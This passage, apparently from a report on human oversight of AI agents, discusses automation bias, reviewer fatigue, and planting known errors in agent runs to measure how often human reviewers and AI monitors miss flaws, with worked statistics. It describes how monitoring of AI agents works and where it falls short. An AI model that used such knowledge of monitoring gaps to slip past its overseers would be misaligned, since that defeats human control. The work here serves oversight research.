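In a later cockpit experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to follow the automated aid's wrong instructions and to overlook events it failed to announce.

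### Warnings, training and shorter sessions

In the same experiment, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) but not errors of omission (overlooking what the system didn't flag). The aquarium error is closer to an omission, since nothing in the final report flags the estimate. Someone who has learned to distrust an agent's recommendations may still not notice that a source is missing.

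General warnings made no significant difference in the research on repeated claims. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which procedures used at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. Training is still cheap compared with a second reviewer, and it might work better if it used real transcripts and taught reviewers where errors tend to occur.

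Limits on session length are meant to counter fatigue. In Mackworth's dial-watching experiment, people missed more signals after the first half hour. At the rates he found, splitting a two-hour watch among four people who each start fresh would reduce missed signals from about 24% to 16%, with no added working time except for handovers. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks and shifts for people who oversee agents, but half an hour may be the wrong limit for a task less monotonous than dial-watching. A reviewer who stops in the middle of a long run also has to remember or reread the earlier steps.

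### Planting known errors

None of these procedures measures how many errors a team's reviewers miss. A team can estimate this by adding known errors to the real work and counting how many of them the reviewers report. Adding errors also makes them less rare, which matters because people miss a larger share of what they seldom see.

Airports routinely test their screeners with planted threats. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often they spot them. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the inspectors know but the staff don't. These precedents show that planted errors can be used to measure detection, but not how much the practice raises the catch rate for real weapons or faulty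 samples.

Researchers have also planted errors in AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), they changed some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a catch rate depends heavily on which errors a team plants. Experts revised their own ratings about as rarely after a planted error (21%) as after a correct rating (17%). Because reviewers can notice an error without acting on it, a test should state which of the two it counts.

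Planting errors in agent activity to test human reviewers is still only a proposal. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have used planted failures to test the AI systems that monitor agents, but they report that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those systems flag. They want companies to measure the share of planted flaws that the monitors and reviewers together fail to catch. If the monitors flag 80% of the flaws and people recognise 60% of those, the whole process finds at most 48%.

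### How many errors to plant

Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, a catch rate of 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's true catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so a colleague who finds 15 of 20 could easily be no better. If the reviewer found 60 of 100 instead, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%.

If one real run in a hundred is wrong, adding ten runs with planted errors to every hundred real ones raises the share of wrong runs from 1% to 10%. In Wolfe and colleagues' search experiment, a difference of that size roughly halved the share of targets that people missed. At ten minutes per check, the planted runs would add 100 minutes of work per hundred real ones. A reviewer who checks 25 real runs a week would need eight weeks to see 20 planted errors, and 40 weeks to see 100. A team of ten could reach 100 in four weeks by pooling its results, but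 that would measure the team as a whole rather than each member.

A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because someone who rejects everything will find every planted error. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes a procedure for science that addresses this. Each test pairs a verified case with a copy in which exactly one fact has been changed, so any difference in the verdicts should come from that fact. For an agent, the verified case could be a run in which the ticket page lists a child price of $24 and the report gives the correct total of $84. The copy would keep the same report but delete the child price from the recorded page. A good reviewer should accept the first version and question the second.

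The trial of this protocol tested an AI evaluator instead of people. Posing as a student, Lavinda gave ChatGPT a set of chemistry results in one correct version and five altered ones. ChatGPT noticed three of the five errors when asked for an ordinary evaluation, and all five after being told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. At first it missed a volume of 2.75 litres that should have been 2.75 millilitres, accepting the figure and calculating a believable yield. The teaching assistant prompt also led it to raise unfounded doubts about the correct version, a problem the trial would have missed if it had used only altered versions. With one conversation per version, the trial illustrates the method but provides little evidence of how often ChatGPT misses errors.

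Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed planted errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, different work or retraining. They warn that any such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working to improve their scores, for instance by looking only for the kinds of error that managers tend to plant. Someone also has to make sure that nobody acts on a planted error that a reviewer has approved.

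Even a careful test probably gives too favourable a result, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Mixing the planted runs into ordinary work on unannounced days would reduce this problem. Confirmed errors from past runs would be more realistic than invented ones, but would include only errors that somebody eventually found.
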